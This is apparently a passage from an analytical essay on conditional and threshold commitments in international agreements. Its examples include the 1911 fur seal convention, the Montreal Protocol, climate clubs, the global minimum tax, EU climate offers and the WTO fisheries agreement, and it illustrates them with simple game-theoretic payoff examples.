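Fur seals in the North Pacific spend most of the year at sea and breed on a few islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. Hunters on land could pick out young males that the herd could spare. Canadian and Japanese crews at sea shot any seal that surfaced, including nursing mothers, and lost many of the carcasses. A ban on sealing at sea was likely to increase the total harvest, but Canada owned no breeding island and would have had no share of it.

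An earlier attempt, the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* of 1897, could take effect only if Britain joined, and Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign policy, rejected it. In February 1911 Britain and the United States agreed on a ban between themselves (FCDO 1911). Article 6 of their treaty delayed the start, apparently until Japan and Russia had also accepted a ban. All four signed the *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911) that July, and it took effect in December.

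The convention banned sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel, except by indigenous hunters in canoes. In return, the countries with breeding islands shared the skins they took on land.

| Owner of the islands | Share of each year's skins that it gave away |
|---|---|
| United States | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan |
| Russia | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan |
| Japan | 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia |

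The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, and could recover the money from their later shares of skins. It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins in a normal year. If it took 6,000 skins, for example, a 15 per cent share would be only 900, so it owed Canada and Japan 1,000 each. Canada and Japan received most of their compensation as a yearly share, so they had a continuing interest in the herd's recovery and would lose that income if the arrangement collapsed.

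The convention also included penalties. The four countries closed their ports to ships engaged in sealing at sea and refused to import skins without an official mark showing they had been lawfully harvested on land. Ships flying another country's flag were not bound by the ban, but they would have lost access to the nearest harbours and the London market.

After fourteen years, any of the four could end the convention for everyone by giving a year's notice, so a country that left couldn't count on the others' restraint. The threat was believable because the Canadian fleet, at least, would have had a strong reason to go back to sea.

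The herds grew several times over. Japan gave notice in October 1940, complaining that the seals ate fish its fleet wanted, and the convention ended a year later. By then Japan and the United States were close to war, and a share of sealskins mattered little in their relations. In 1957 Japan, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which again banned sealing at sea except for research.

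This bargain was easier to strike than most because it had only four parties and the ban itself produced a crop they could count and divide. A treaty against pollution produces no such crop, so any payment has to come out of somebody's budget.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and to clean electronics. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, the protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties responsible for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Governments met this condition in time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

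The first duty was light. In the official text published by FCDO (1990), each party had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from the seventh month after entry into force, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) set the next limit at half the 1986 level, from July 1998. Later amendments turned these cuts into a complete phase-out.

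Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from those countries. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to them and stop buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could escape these limits if the members found that it was obeying the rules anyway, so the limits penalized conduct more than non-membership.

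The threshold and the trade limits reinforced each other. Trade limits imposed by a handful of small countries would have put little pressure on outsiders. Because of the two-thirds rule, outsiders faced limits from the first day in countries that used most of the world's CFCs. The trade limits also made it safer to ratify early, since a chemical company could not move its factory to a country outside the protocol and sell back to its old customers. In the ten-country game, this corresponds to combining a threshold of seven with a penalty that starts to work at seven.

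Many developing countries used few CFCs and had done little to damage the ozone layer, but expected to need more CFCs as people bought refrigerators. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. Producers in other member countries could exceed their own limits by up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, partly to supply these countries. A poor country could therefore keep importing CFCs for the time being if it joined, but stood to lose that access if it stayed out.

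China and India still held back, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the replacements. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if other developing countries, mainly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A country qualified for the money by having low consumption, regardless of when it joined, so rich countries could not become eligible by waiting. China and India as a group did gain by holding out, though, since the fund did not exist when the first countries ratified.

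By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The IPCC calls it one of the few exceptions to the general rule of incomplete participation. It reports that writers on the subject widely cite the trade limits and the money available only to members as a major reason for the full participation.

### Did cheap substitutes do most of the work?

A rival explanation is that giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The big producers could expect to sell replacements at higher prices. The benefits were also very large, because a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits of American cuts would exceed $1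 trillion even if no other country acted.

If that estimate was even roughly right, cutting CFCs cost the United States less than the country itself gained, so it would have made the cuts without a treaty. Its position was that of a country whose cost of acting is below 1, so the ten-country game doesn't describe it. For the largest consumers, then, much of the credit does seem to belong to low costs and high benefits, since trade sanctions can't explain why the countries that wrote them wanted the agreement.

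The explanation works less well for the countries that came later. India and China expected smaller benefits than the United States, and had told the others that they would not pay for replacements. South Korea, which joined in 1992, had an obvious reason to worry about its export markets for refrigerators and cars. CFC smuggling was common even in rich countries in the 1990s, which suggests that the old chemicals were still cheaper for many users.

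The treaty was also partly responsible for the substitutes. Replacements for several important uses were not ready in 1987, and companies had little reason to build factories for more expensive chemicals while customers could keep buying the old ones. A binding timetable across most of the world market gave companies that reason.

The trade limits, the fund and the new chemicals all arrived within a few years, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. Most plausibly, low costs made deep cuts acceptable to the countries that started the protocol, and the trade limits and the fund led most of the others to join. Countries would be less willing to accept a treaty that copied the trade limits without the low costs.

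### A tariff on staying out

Climate change is such a case, because cutting carbon dioxide is expensive and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked how large a penalty would be needed to bring countries in. Members of his club would each maintain a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff, such as 2 per cent, on all imports from non-members.

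He preferred a uniform tariff to a duty based on the carbon emitted in making each product, like the one the European Union now charges on imports such as steel and cement. A uniform tariff penalises a country for staying out, whatever it exports, while a carbon duty covers only emissions from goods that cross a border. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

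His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins if it expects to gain. It uses data on their output, emissions and trade, and estimates of what cutting emissions and paying tariffs would cost them. He ran it with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent, then searched for groups that no set of regions could gain by leaving or joining.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
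|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing members |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing members |

In Nordhaus's model, no country joins without a tariff on non-members. When he started the model with the industrial countries that took on targets under the Kyoto Protocol, that group fell apart every time. A small tariff brings in every country when the agreed carbon price is $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff does not.

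This happens because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff's cost to an outsider does not depend on the carbon price. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so a price four times as high makes the cuts sixteen times as expensive. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff, and as in the problem of the first joiners, the tariff costs outsiders little because so few members charge it.

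Nordhaus works through the choice facing the United States at a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent, assuming all other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Joining leaves the United States $44.1 billion better off than staying out. Most of that is the $36.7 billion in the third row, which it would gain by charging the tariff to countries still outside. A large importer can gain this way because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. Without that gain, joining would still be better than staying out, but by only $7.4 billion, the difference between −1.2 and −8.6.

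Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. If they put their own tariffs on the club's exports, members could lose what they gain from charging theirs, and the earliest members could face retaliation from the most trading partners. In the model, a country that starts a club alone comes out ahead because it can tax everyone else's exports without retaliation. It is hard to imagine any country trying that, except perhaps the largest.

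Trade law is the other main objection. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised one another equal treatment and set ceilings on their tariffs. Nordhaus accepts that a uniform tariff on outsiders would conflict with existing law, and proposes amendments that would allow it and forbid retaliation. But under WTO rules, an amendment to the equal-treatment clause takes effect only when every member accepts it. The free-riders facing the tariff could therefore veto the amendment that would allow it.

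Nordhaus also warns of the danger to a trading system that took decades to build, and presents his results as an extended example, not a treaty proposal. He would exempt the poorest countries but otherwise leaves out payments between members because he thinks they make groups unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and any two can make a new deal, two can agree on 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. Montreal's fund did not break up in this way, perhaps because it paid for defined costs instead of dividing the whole gain.

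### Collecting the tax that others leave

The global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, has a penalty that raises money for the countries that impose it. It came out of the same negotiations as Pillar One but needs no treaty threshold, because each country can write the rules into its own law when it chooses. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) restates the 2021 bargain that no member of the negotiating group has to adopt the rules, but all accept that other members may apply them.

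The rules set a minimum rate of 15 per cent, country by country, for multinationals with revenue above €750 million. Suppose such a company makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside an allowance for wages and equipment, the company owes a further €10 million to somebody. GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) sets out who may collect it:

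1. The low-tax country itself comes first, if it has a domestic top-up tax.
2. Otherwise the country of the parent company can collect the money.
3. If that country has no such rule either, other countries where the group operates can divide the bill among themselves.

A low-tax country that stays out therefore gives up €10 million without becoming any more attractive to the company. Once enough other countries have the second and third rules, it does best to collect the tax itself. Here too, the pressure to join depends on how many countries already have. If a single country taxed its own multinationals' foreign profits, they might move their headquarters abroad, and the third rule removes much of the reason to move only if many countries apply it. The European Union helped solve this problem with a 2022 directive that committed its members together. By August 2026, more than 60 countries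 had put the minimum tax into effect.

The third rule also applied to companies from countries that had refused to join, which was the United States' main grievance. When President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, his administration objected to foreign governments taxing American income. Congress then considered a form of retaliation that Nordhaus's model leaves out. According to IBFD (2025), a tax research organisation, the proposed section 899 would have put surcharges on investors from countries whose taxes on American multinationals were deemed discriminatory.

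Section 899 worked without becoming law. In a statement of 28 June 2025, the G7 (2025) accepted the idea of exempting groups with an American parent from the second and third rules, on the grounds that the United States had its own minimum tax. The ministers called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) reports that all 147 members of the wider group then agreed to a "side by side" system. The exemption applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package Released* (2026).

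Any country whose domestic and worldwide taxes meet the test can apply, but A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* noted in January that only the United States had qualified. American groups still have to pay the first kind of top-up, which the country where they earn the profit collects. They are exempt only from the top-ups that other countries could collect if that country did not.

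This weakens the pressure on low-tax countries. Before the change, a country without a top-up tax lost the revenue from every large multinational that it taxed lightly. Now it can again offer an American group a lower tax bill, limited by what the United States charges on foreign income. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put that rate at about 14 per cent. American law applies it to a company's total foreign income, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. The low-tax country still has two reasons to adopt the top-up tax. It can collect from groups based elsewhere, and members have promised to credit such taxes like any other foreign income tax, so part of the money would come from the US Treasury instead of the company.

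Zorka Milin, a campaigner for corporate transparency quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. That seems right, since the countries that had adopted the tax kept it, while the United States, the largest outsider, used threats to obtain an exemption that a small outsider could hardly have got. Armitage and Perez say the exemption "perhaps encourages" companies to locate in the United States.

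The dispute is not quite over. In September, Belgium's Constitutional Court let an American business group continue its challenge to the third rule, because the Belgian subsidiaries of American companies might still be affected (Pinner, 2026, *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*). The 147 countries and jurisdictions behind the package have also agreed to review the whole arrangement by 2029. They will look for companies moving their headquarters to escape the tax, and for profits shifting to low-tax countries without a top-up. They have promised to act on any substantial risk they find, but have not said how.

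## Acting before everyone has joined

Countries that have ratified a treaty may wait years for the last few ratifications. In the meantime, they can apply part of the treaty at home, try out its inspections, or follow the whole text among themselves. But a government that already benefits from its neighbours' restraint has less reason to ratify, so early action meant to encourage other countries to join can also deter them.

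### A minimum in the meantime

Suppose six countries have ratified in the ten-country game with a threshold of seven. A seventh gains by ratifying if the six do nothing until it joins, but not if they immediately do everything the treaty requires and are sure to continue. The six could also do only part of what the treaty requires.

| Share of the action the six take while waiting | Each of the six gets | Seventh country if it stays out | Seventh country if it ratifies |
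|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

A seventh country still gains by ratifying if the six do less than about 58 per cent of the full action (3.5 divided by 6) without it. The six could therefore promise a fifth of the full action unconditionally and the rest once a seventh country joins. Each would gain 0.5 while waiting. If only three countries ratified, each would lose 0.1 by doing the same fifth, so even this small first step needs more than three countries to be worthwhile.

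As with any threshold, though, a reluctant government may expect the six to lose patience and go ahead in full without it. That would bring each of the six 2.5.

### What the law allows before entry into force

Two articles of the Vienna Convention apply between the conclusion of a treaty and its entry into force, as Rydberg (2024) explains in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*. Article 18 requires states not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose during this period, but it doesn't require them to start carrying out the treaty. A state that has signed a treaty to return looted paintings must not burn them while its parliament deliberates, but it doesn't have to return any yet. A government that has signed a treaty to cut pollution and goes on polluting at its usual rate has probably breached nothing.

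The United States released itself from this duty in 2002 by announcing that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed less than two years earlier.

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention goes further by letting states apply all or part of a treaty before it is in force, if the treaty allows this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless the negotiating states agree otherwise, a state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* traces how the drafters changed provisional "entry into force" to provisional "application". The change makes clear that applying a treaty early does not meet its threshold for entry into force.

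The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade is the most successful example of provisional application, and it predates the Vienna Convention. Under its text, it would enter into force once countries with 85 per cent of the members' trade had accepted it. Eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply it provisionally from January 1948. It never formally entered into force, yet it governed much of world trade for 47 years, and well over a hundred governments had joined by the time the WTO replaced it.

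But governments applying the agreement provisionally could keep existing laws that conflicted with much of it, and some of those laws lasted as long as the agreement did. Since trade was flowing, nobody had much reason to insist on applying the agreement in full.

Provisional application can bind a government more tightly than it expects. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 without ratifying it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion for breaching the treaty. Russia argued that its own law had not allowed provisional application of the relevant clauses. A Dutch court agreed and set the awards aside in 2016, but a higher court restored them in 2020. A government that wants its parliament to have the final say may therefore prefer to act early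 under domestic law, as the nuclear powers did with their moratoria on testing.

### Matches and working hours

Two attempts in the early twentieth century to protect factory workers by treaty turned out very differently. Matches made with white phosphorus would strike on any surface, but its fumes rotted the jawbones of the people who worked with it. According to later accounts, a draft ban agreed at a conference in Berne in May 1905 was to take effect only if every state represented there accepted it and Japan, a large exporter of matches, did too.

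Governments dropped that condition the next year. Seven states signed the final convention in September 1906, and it took effect on 1 January 1912, according to the entry *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register. Members had to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white-phosphorus matches, so a factory that stopped using white phosphorus did not have to compete with cheaper white-phosphorus matches in its home market.

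Britain was not among the seven. That October, a member of Parliament asked whether the British delegates had walked out of the discussion in Berne, and the home secretary denied it (Hansard, 1906). Britain banned the matches by law in 1908 and gave notice on 28 December that it was joining the convention (UK Treaty Series, 1909). The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) counts ten ratifications before the First World War. Thirteen more countries, including China, India and Japan, joined after the first International Labour Conference recommended the convention in 1919.

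The original condition would have delayed all this. Belgium attended the 1905 conference but, according to Verdragenbank, did not join the convention until December 1922, almost eleven years after it took effect for the first members. If everyone had been waiting for Belgium, it might have joined sooner, or it might have asked for something in return.

The 1919 conference also adopted a convention limiting work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It needed only two ratifications to take effect, and did so on 13 June 1921 (UK Parliament, *Convention concerning Limiting hours of work in industrial undertakings*). Some governments made their own ratifications conditional on those of their competitors. The minister of labour listed their conditions in Hansard (1938).

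| Country | Its ratification would take effect once these had ratified |
|---|---|
| Austria | The chief industrial states of Europe that belonged to the International Labour Organisation (ILO), and the neighbours with which Austria had economic relations |
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | Any three of the ILO's "States of chief industrial importance" |

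Neither Britain nor Germany ever ratified, so the conditions set by Austria, France and Italy were never met. It is less clear whether Latvia's was. Belgium, Canada and India, all on the ILO's list of eight chief industrial states in the 1920s, had ratified outright by 1938. But the list changed in the 1930s after the United States and the Soviet Union joined the ILO, and the British minister still counted Latvia's ratification as conditional. Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention* lists Spain among five conditional ratifications in 1930, but by 1938 it was on the unconditional list. Britain and Germany still had not ratified, so Spain had probably stopped waiting for them.

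The four conditional ratifications could work only if Britain and Germany wanted the convention, and a promise from France was not enough to persuade them. In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Italy met in London and agreed on how to read the disputed clauses. Belgium ratified the convention that September, and France ratified it conditionally the following year. Britain instead asked for it to be revised. In 1938, after Germany had left the ILO, a member of Parliament was still asking the minister to find out what conditions Germany would set.

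The wording would have caused trouble even among willing governments. Italy was waiting for France to ratify but had not specified whether France's conditional ratification counted. If Britain had then made its ratification conditional on France's, a strict official could have concluded that neither Britain nor France had ratified.

Does this prove that governments should simply go ahead? Not by itself, because matches were the easier case. Factories already had a safer substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, and most of the first seven signatories had already banned white phosphorus or decided to. Shorter hours affected the costs of nearly every industry, including exporters that an import ban could not help. The waiting governments also did the hours convention only limited harm, since 18 countries had ratified without conditions by 1938. (India's ratification asked less of it: Hansard (1925)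 notes that the convention allowed India a 60-hour week.)

Still, the low thresholds let both conventions take effect, and the match ban later gained most of the countries whose absence had worried its drafters. In the hours case, conditional ratification added little beyond a public record of which countries each government was waiting for. Hansard also reports that other governments had explained their hesitation by pointing to inaction elsewhere, which they could do without ratifying anything.

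### Europe's offer of 30 per cent

In March 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". The governments did not define either condition. *The Limits of Entrapment* (Skovgaard, 2013) reconstructs the negotiations from documents and interviews with officials.

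The split target was a compromise between wanting to give other countries an incentive and fearing, as a Commission official put it to Skovgaard, "being stuck with the 20 per cent target forever". Poland and Italy doubted that a high target was wise when other countries had none. They gave way partly because no leader wanted to be the only one spoiling an agreement on which the others had staked their reputations. They also had little time to build a case, because the environment ministers made their decision only six weeks after the Commission's proposal.

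The EU never moved to 30 per cent. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, its governments agreed that other countries' offers did not meet the condition, but some wanted to go to 30 per cent anyway to get the talks moving. At the conference, the leaders of Britain, France and Spain supported the move, Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, wanted the United States to raise its offer first, and Poland's prime minister opposed it. The Commission twice asked each leader how many tonnes of extra cuts their country could provide, but the conference ended before they reached a decision.

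There was no agreed measure of "comparable", so another government couldn't know what it had to do to obtain Europe's extra ten-point cut. The campaign group CAN Europe (2009) claimed that even a 30 per cent cut would be weaker than most other developed countries' pledges, citing a study that put the EU's fair share at 35 per cent. Van Ierland, in a 2010 presentation, tied the condition to cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by developed countries.

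A precise condition would probably have failed too. The developed countries' pledges after Copenhagen, including the EU's own, added up to a cut of roughly 12 to 18 per cent from 1990 levels. The American pledge of a 17 per cent cut from 2005 levels was equivalent to only about 4 per cent from 1990. Some of the larger offers were also conditional. Japan would cut by 25 per cent if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement, and Australia had one target for acting alone and two higher ones that depended on what other countries did.

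Two other weaknesses seem more important. First, the reward was small. An extra tenth off the EU's emissions came to about 1 per cent of the world's, hardly enough to change votes in the US Senate. Skovgaard notes that no other government asked for the 30 per cent in Copenhagen. Second, all the member states had to make a new decision to move to the higher figure. In 2008 they had written the 20 per cent target into law and divided up the cuts needed to meet it, but they had never agreed who would make the additional cuts.

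European governments were less willing to make the 30 per cent cut when they discussed it again. Finance and industry ministries had become involved, the economic crisis dominated the leaders' agenda, and the failure in Copenhagen had discredited the idea that Europe could lead by example. In 2010 the Commission argued that the crisis had made cutting emissions so much cheaper that a 30 per cent cut would cost little more than a 20 per cent cut had once been expected to cost. Poland and others replied that the larger cut would still harm industry and would achieve little if Europe acted alone. The offer remained open, and a November 2014 copy of the European Commission's *The 2020 climate and energy package* still listed it.

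EU emissions in 2020 were more than 30 per cent below the 1990 level. The pandemic accounts for some of that, but emissions had already fallen by well over 20 per cent by 2019. The EU had offered this cut on the condition that other countries joined, then largely made it without them. A country that suspected in 2009 that this would happen had no reason to offer anything in return.

The EU had made a similar offer in 1997, when it proposed a 15 per cent cut in emissions if others matched it. At Kyoto, it agreed to a target of 8 per cent.

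### Offers that adjust to what others do

The EU offered only two levels of emissions cuts, 20 and 30 per cent. It could instead have promised to raise its cut steadily from 20 to 30 per cent as other developed countries' combined cut rose from 10 to 25 per cent. A combined cut of 15 per cent would then have brought an EU cut of about 23 per cent. Each increase by other governments within that range would have earned a larger EU cut, and there would have been no single threshold to argue about.

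MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) proposed a different remedy in *Price Carbon*, two months before the Paris conference. They argued that a common commitment, "I will if you will", could solve the problem, but that individual commitments followed by reviews would not. Countries would negotiate a single minimum carbon price that applied to all of them. This avoids the dispute over the meaning of "comparable", because a price needs no base year. Each government could still choose a tax, tradable permits or a mixture of the two (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2015, *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*).

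A change to the ten-country game shows why a common commitment helps. Suppose each country can take any fraction of the full action. Each names the fraction it would accept for everyone, and the lowest fraction named binds all ten. A country risks nothing by naming 100 per cent. If another country names less, that lower figure binds everyone anyway. If its own figure would have been the lowest, naming a higher one also raises the effort of the other nine, which benefits it. All ten should therefore name 100 per cent, although each would pledge nothing if its pledge bound only itself.

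The rule works less well when countries benefit unequally. A country that gains only 0.2 from each country's action would lose 1.5 if all ten acted in full, so it would name zero and hold every country to zero unless the others paid it enough to accept more. For much the same reason, MacKay and colleagues propose transfers through a green fund to win low-emitting countries' support for a high price. The rule also assumes that every country accepts being bound by the result. If a country can leave while the other nine still act, it has the same incentive to free-ride as in the original game.

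Parties can avoid depending on the lowest offer by making their conditions less strict. Suppose A and B each offer 10 units of effort, or 20 if the others do enough, while C offers only 10.

| A's and B's condition for doing 20 | What A sees if B does 20 | Outcome for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the others does at least 15 | B does 20, but C does only 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| The others average at least 15 | B and C average exactly 15 | 20, 20, 10 |

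Whether A and B should relax the condition depends on C. Let each unit cost the party that supplies it 1.8 and give all three parties a benefit of 1. At 10 units each, everybody gets 12. With the averaging condition, A and B get 14 and C gets 32. If C really can't do more, the softer condition is better for all three. If C could do 15, the strict condition would have given it a strong reason to, because its payoff would have risen from 12 to 28. By relaxing the condition, A and B give up that pressure for a gain of 2 each. (If each unit cost more than 2, they would lose by going to 20 without C.)

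The averaging condition has two faults of its own. First, it is consistent for A and B each to do 20 because the other does, but also for all three to stay at 10, so somebody has to collect the offers and pick the higher result. Second, if C does 9, or an inspector merely thinks it did, the average falls to 14.5 and both A and B drop back to 10.

A sliding offer avoids both problems. Suppose A and B each promise to do 5 more than the other two do on average, up to 20.

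| C does | A and B each end up doing | C's payoff | A's and B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 26 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| 12 | 20 | 30.4 | 16 |

For each level of effort by C, the two promises are consistent with only one level of effort from A and one from B. Each unit C adds, up to 10, leads A and B to add one each, so C receives a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1.8. A small disagreement about C's effort now has a small effect. Past 10, A and B have reached their limit, so C has no reason to add more.

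In 2018, the economists Philipp Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler published a version for yes-or-no decisions, called the binary conditional contribution mechanism. Each participant states how many must contribute, including itself, before it will do so, and the rules then select a group in which everyone's condition is met. In the ten-country game, suppose six countries ask for at least seven participants, three ask for at least nine, and one refuses outright. Nine countries act, and each gets 5.5. If one of the three also refused, only eight would remain, so the other two that asked for nine would drop out. The remaining six would then fall short of the seven they asked for, and nobody would act. The country that refused would lose its 5.5. If all nine had asked for only four, it could have refused and received 8, because the other eight would still have acted.

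Countries therefore protect themselves by asking for the largest group they can realistically get and lowering their demands in a later round if they asked for too much. Reischmann and Oechssler showed that every stable outcome is efficient when players adjust in this cautious way, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In their laboratory experiment, players contributed significantly more under the mechanism than under ordinary voluntary giving.

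Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested the common commitment in 2021. Players with different costs and benefits negotiated over contributions to a public good and could choose whether to take part. Some groups negotiated a common commitment for everyone, some made individual commitments like those under the Paris Agreement, and some negotiated a package tailored to each player. The common commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not agreements were enforceable, though it gained the most from enforcement.

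That result favours simple terms. A tailored package can in theory suit unequal players better, but it gives them more to argue about, and a sophisticated formula may do the same. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether governments would accept a uniform price. The governments in Paris chose individual pledges, perhaps because these required so little of each government. In these experiments, a computer also carried out the conditional promises, whereas A and B would have to raise their effort themselves and could find reasons not to.

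### Small steps

A party that can't get a full agreement can still take a first step alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model. A small step limits the loss if nobody follows. It can also show how burdensome the full action would be and let inspectors practise before the stakes are high. The Montreal Protocol's members moved from a freeze on CFCs to a full phase-out as replacements began to look feasible.

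Acting in steps also lets parties respond to one another. Suppose the ten countries divide the full action into five equal steps and check what happened after each one. When all ten take a step, each gains 1.3. A country that skips a step gains an extra 0.5 that time, but if the others then stop, it loses the 1.3 it would have gained from each remaining step. If it skipped the first step, it would lose 5.2 over the other four.

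A member can skip the fifth and final step without penalty, because the others have no sixth step to withhold in response. If everyone expects the fifth step to fail, threatening to withhold it won't deter anyone from skipping the fourth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. An open-ended programme is safer. So is a duty that members have to keep up every year, because they can still stop performing it if someone skips the last step.

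In practice, the greater danger is that parties stop early because the first step has satisfied them. Negotiators usually begin with the easiest and least disputed measures. The harder ones then have fewer supporters, and there are no easy concessions left to trade for them. Voters who have seen ministers celebrate an agreement may also think the issue is settled. The EU's 20 per cent target became law while its 30 per cent target remained an offer, much as the Commission official had feared.

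### A first stage that expires

Negotiators at the WTO tried to guard against this with a deadline. Some government subsidies help fishing fleets catch more fish than the stocks can replace. The WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022) bans subsidies for vessels caught fishing illegally, for fishing overfished stocks (unless the subsidy helps to rebuild them), and for fishing on the parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Negotiators dropped the broader and more important category, subsidies that make fleets too large, and promised to return to it.

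Under Article 12, the agreement ends immediately if members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of its entry into force, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. USTR, the US government's trade office, presented the clause as a way to maintain momentum. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, once two thirds of the members had accepted it, so the deadline is 15 September 2029.

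A deadline of this kind puts pressure only on governments that would rather have both stages than neither. Suppose a government values the first stage alone at 1, both stages together at 0.5, and neither at 0. It would stop at the first stage if it could, but the clause makes it choose between both stages and neither, so it accepts the second. If it instead values both stages together at −1, it will let the agreement lapse, and the clause will have ended the first stage without producing the second.

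Members that never accepted the first stage have less to lose if the agreement lapses. They will lose the benefit of the others' restraint but will have no rules of their own to give up. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that 42 members, a quarter of the total, had not ratified, and that they account for almost 20 per cent of the world's sea catch. Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, is one of them, and it argues that the proposals for the second stage violate the law of the sea. SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* reports that the United States and India also oppose the current proposals.

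The talks have gone on, with interruptions, since 2001, according to Trade β Blog. They stopped for about a year and resumed in September 2026 with a series of discussion weeks. Their chair, Leslie Ramsammy, hopes full negotiations can restart in 2027, in time for a ministerial conference expected in 2028.

On 29 October members examined the first 34 notifications under the agreement's first stage (WTO, *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee*, 2026). Developing countries' subsidies for fishing in their own waters cannot be challenged under the main bans until September 2027, so those bans may apply in full for only two years before they expire. *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a paper by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says the reporting duties may burden poorer members while large subsidisers keep much of their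 freedom.

Most members will probably want to keep the first stage if the second isn't ready by 2029, and the General Council can extend it. If governments count on an extension, the deadline will put little pressure on them. But the council normally decides by consensus, so a member that dislikes the existing rules could end them by objecting.

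## Checking the condition and releasing parties when others defect

Most conditional commitments depend on conduct that is hard to check. A country that promises to act if others act needs to know whether they have started and, later, whether they have stopped. In the fisheries agreement, for example, it is much harder to find out whether members have really stopped subsidising illegal fishing than whether the agreement has reached its deadline.

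The parties therefore have to agree on who decides whether a condition has been met or broken, what counts as evidence, and how quickly a breach must be detected. They also have to agree on how far one breach releases the other parties from their obligations. A release clause frees a party from its obligation if others break the agreement or stay outside it. The release can be complete or partial, and it can apply towards everyone or only towards the offender.

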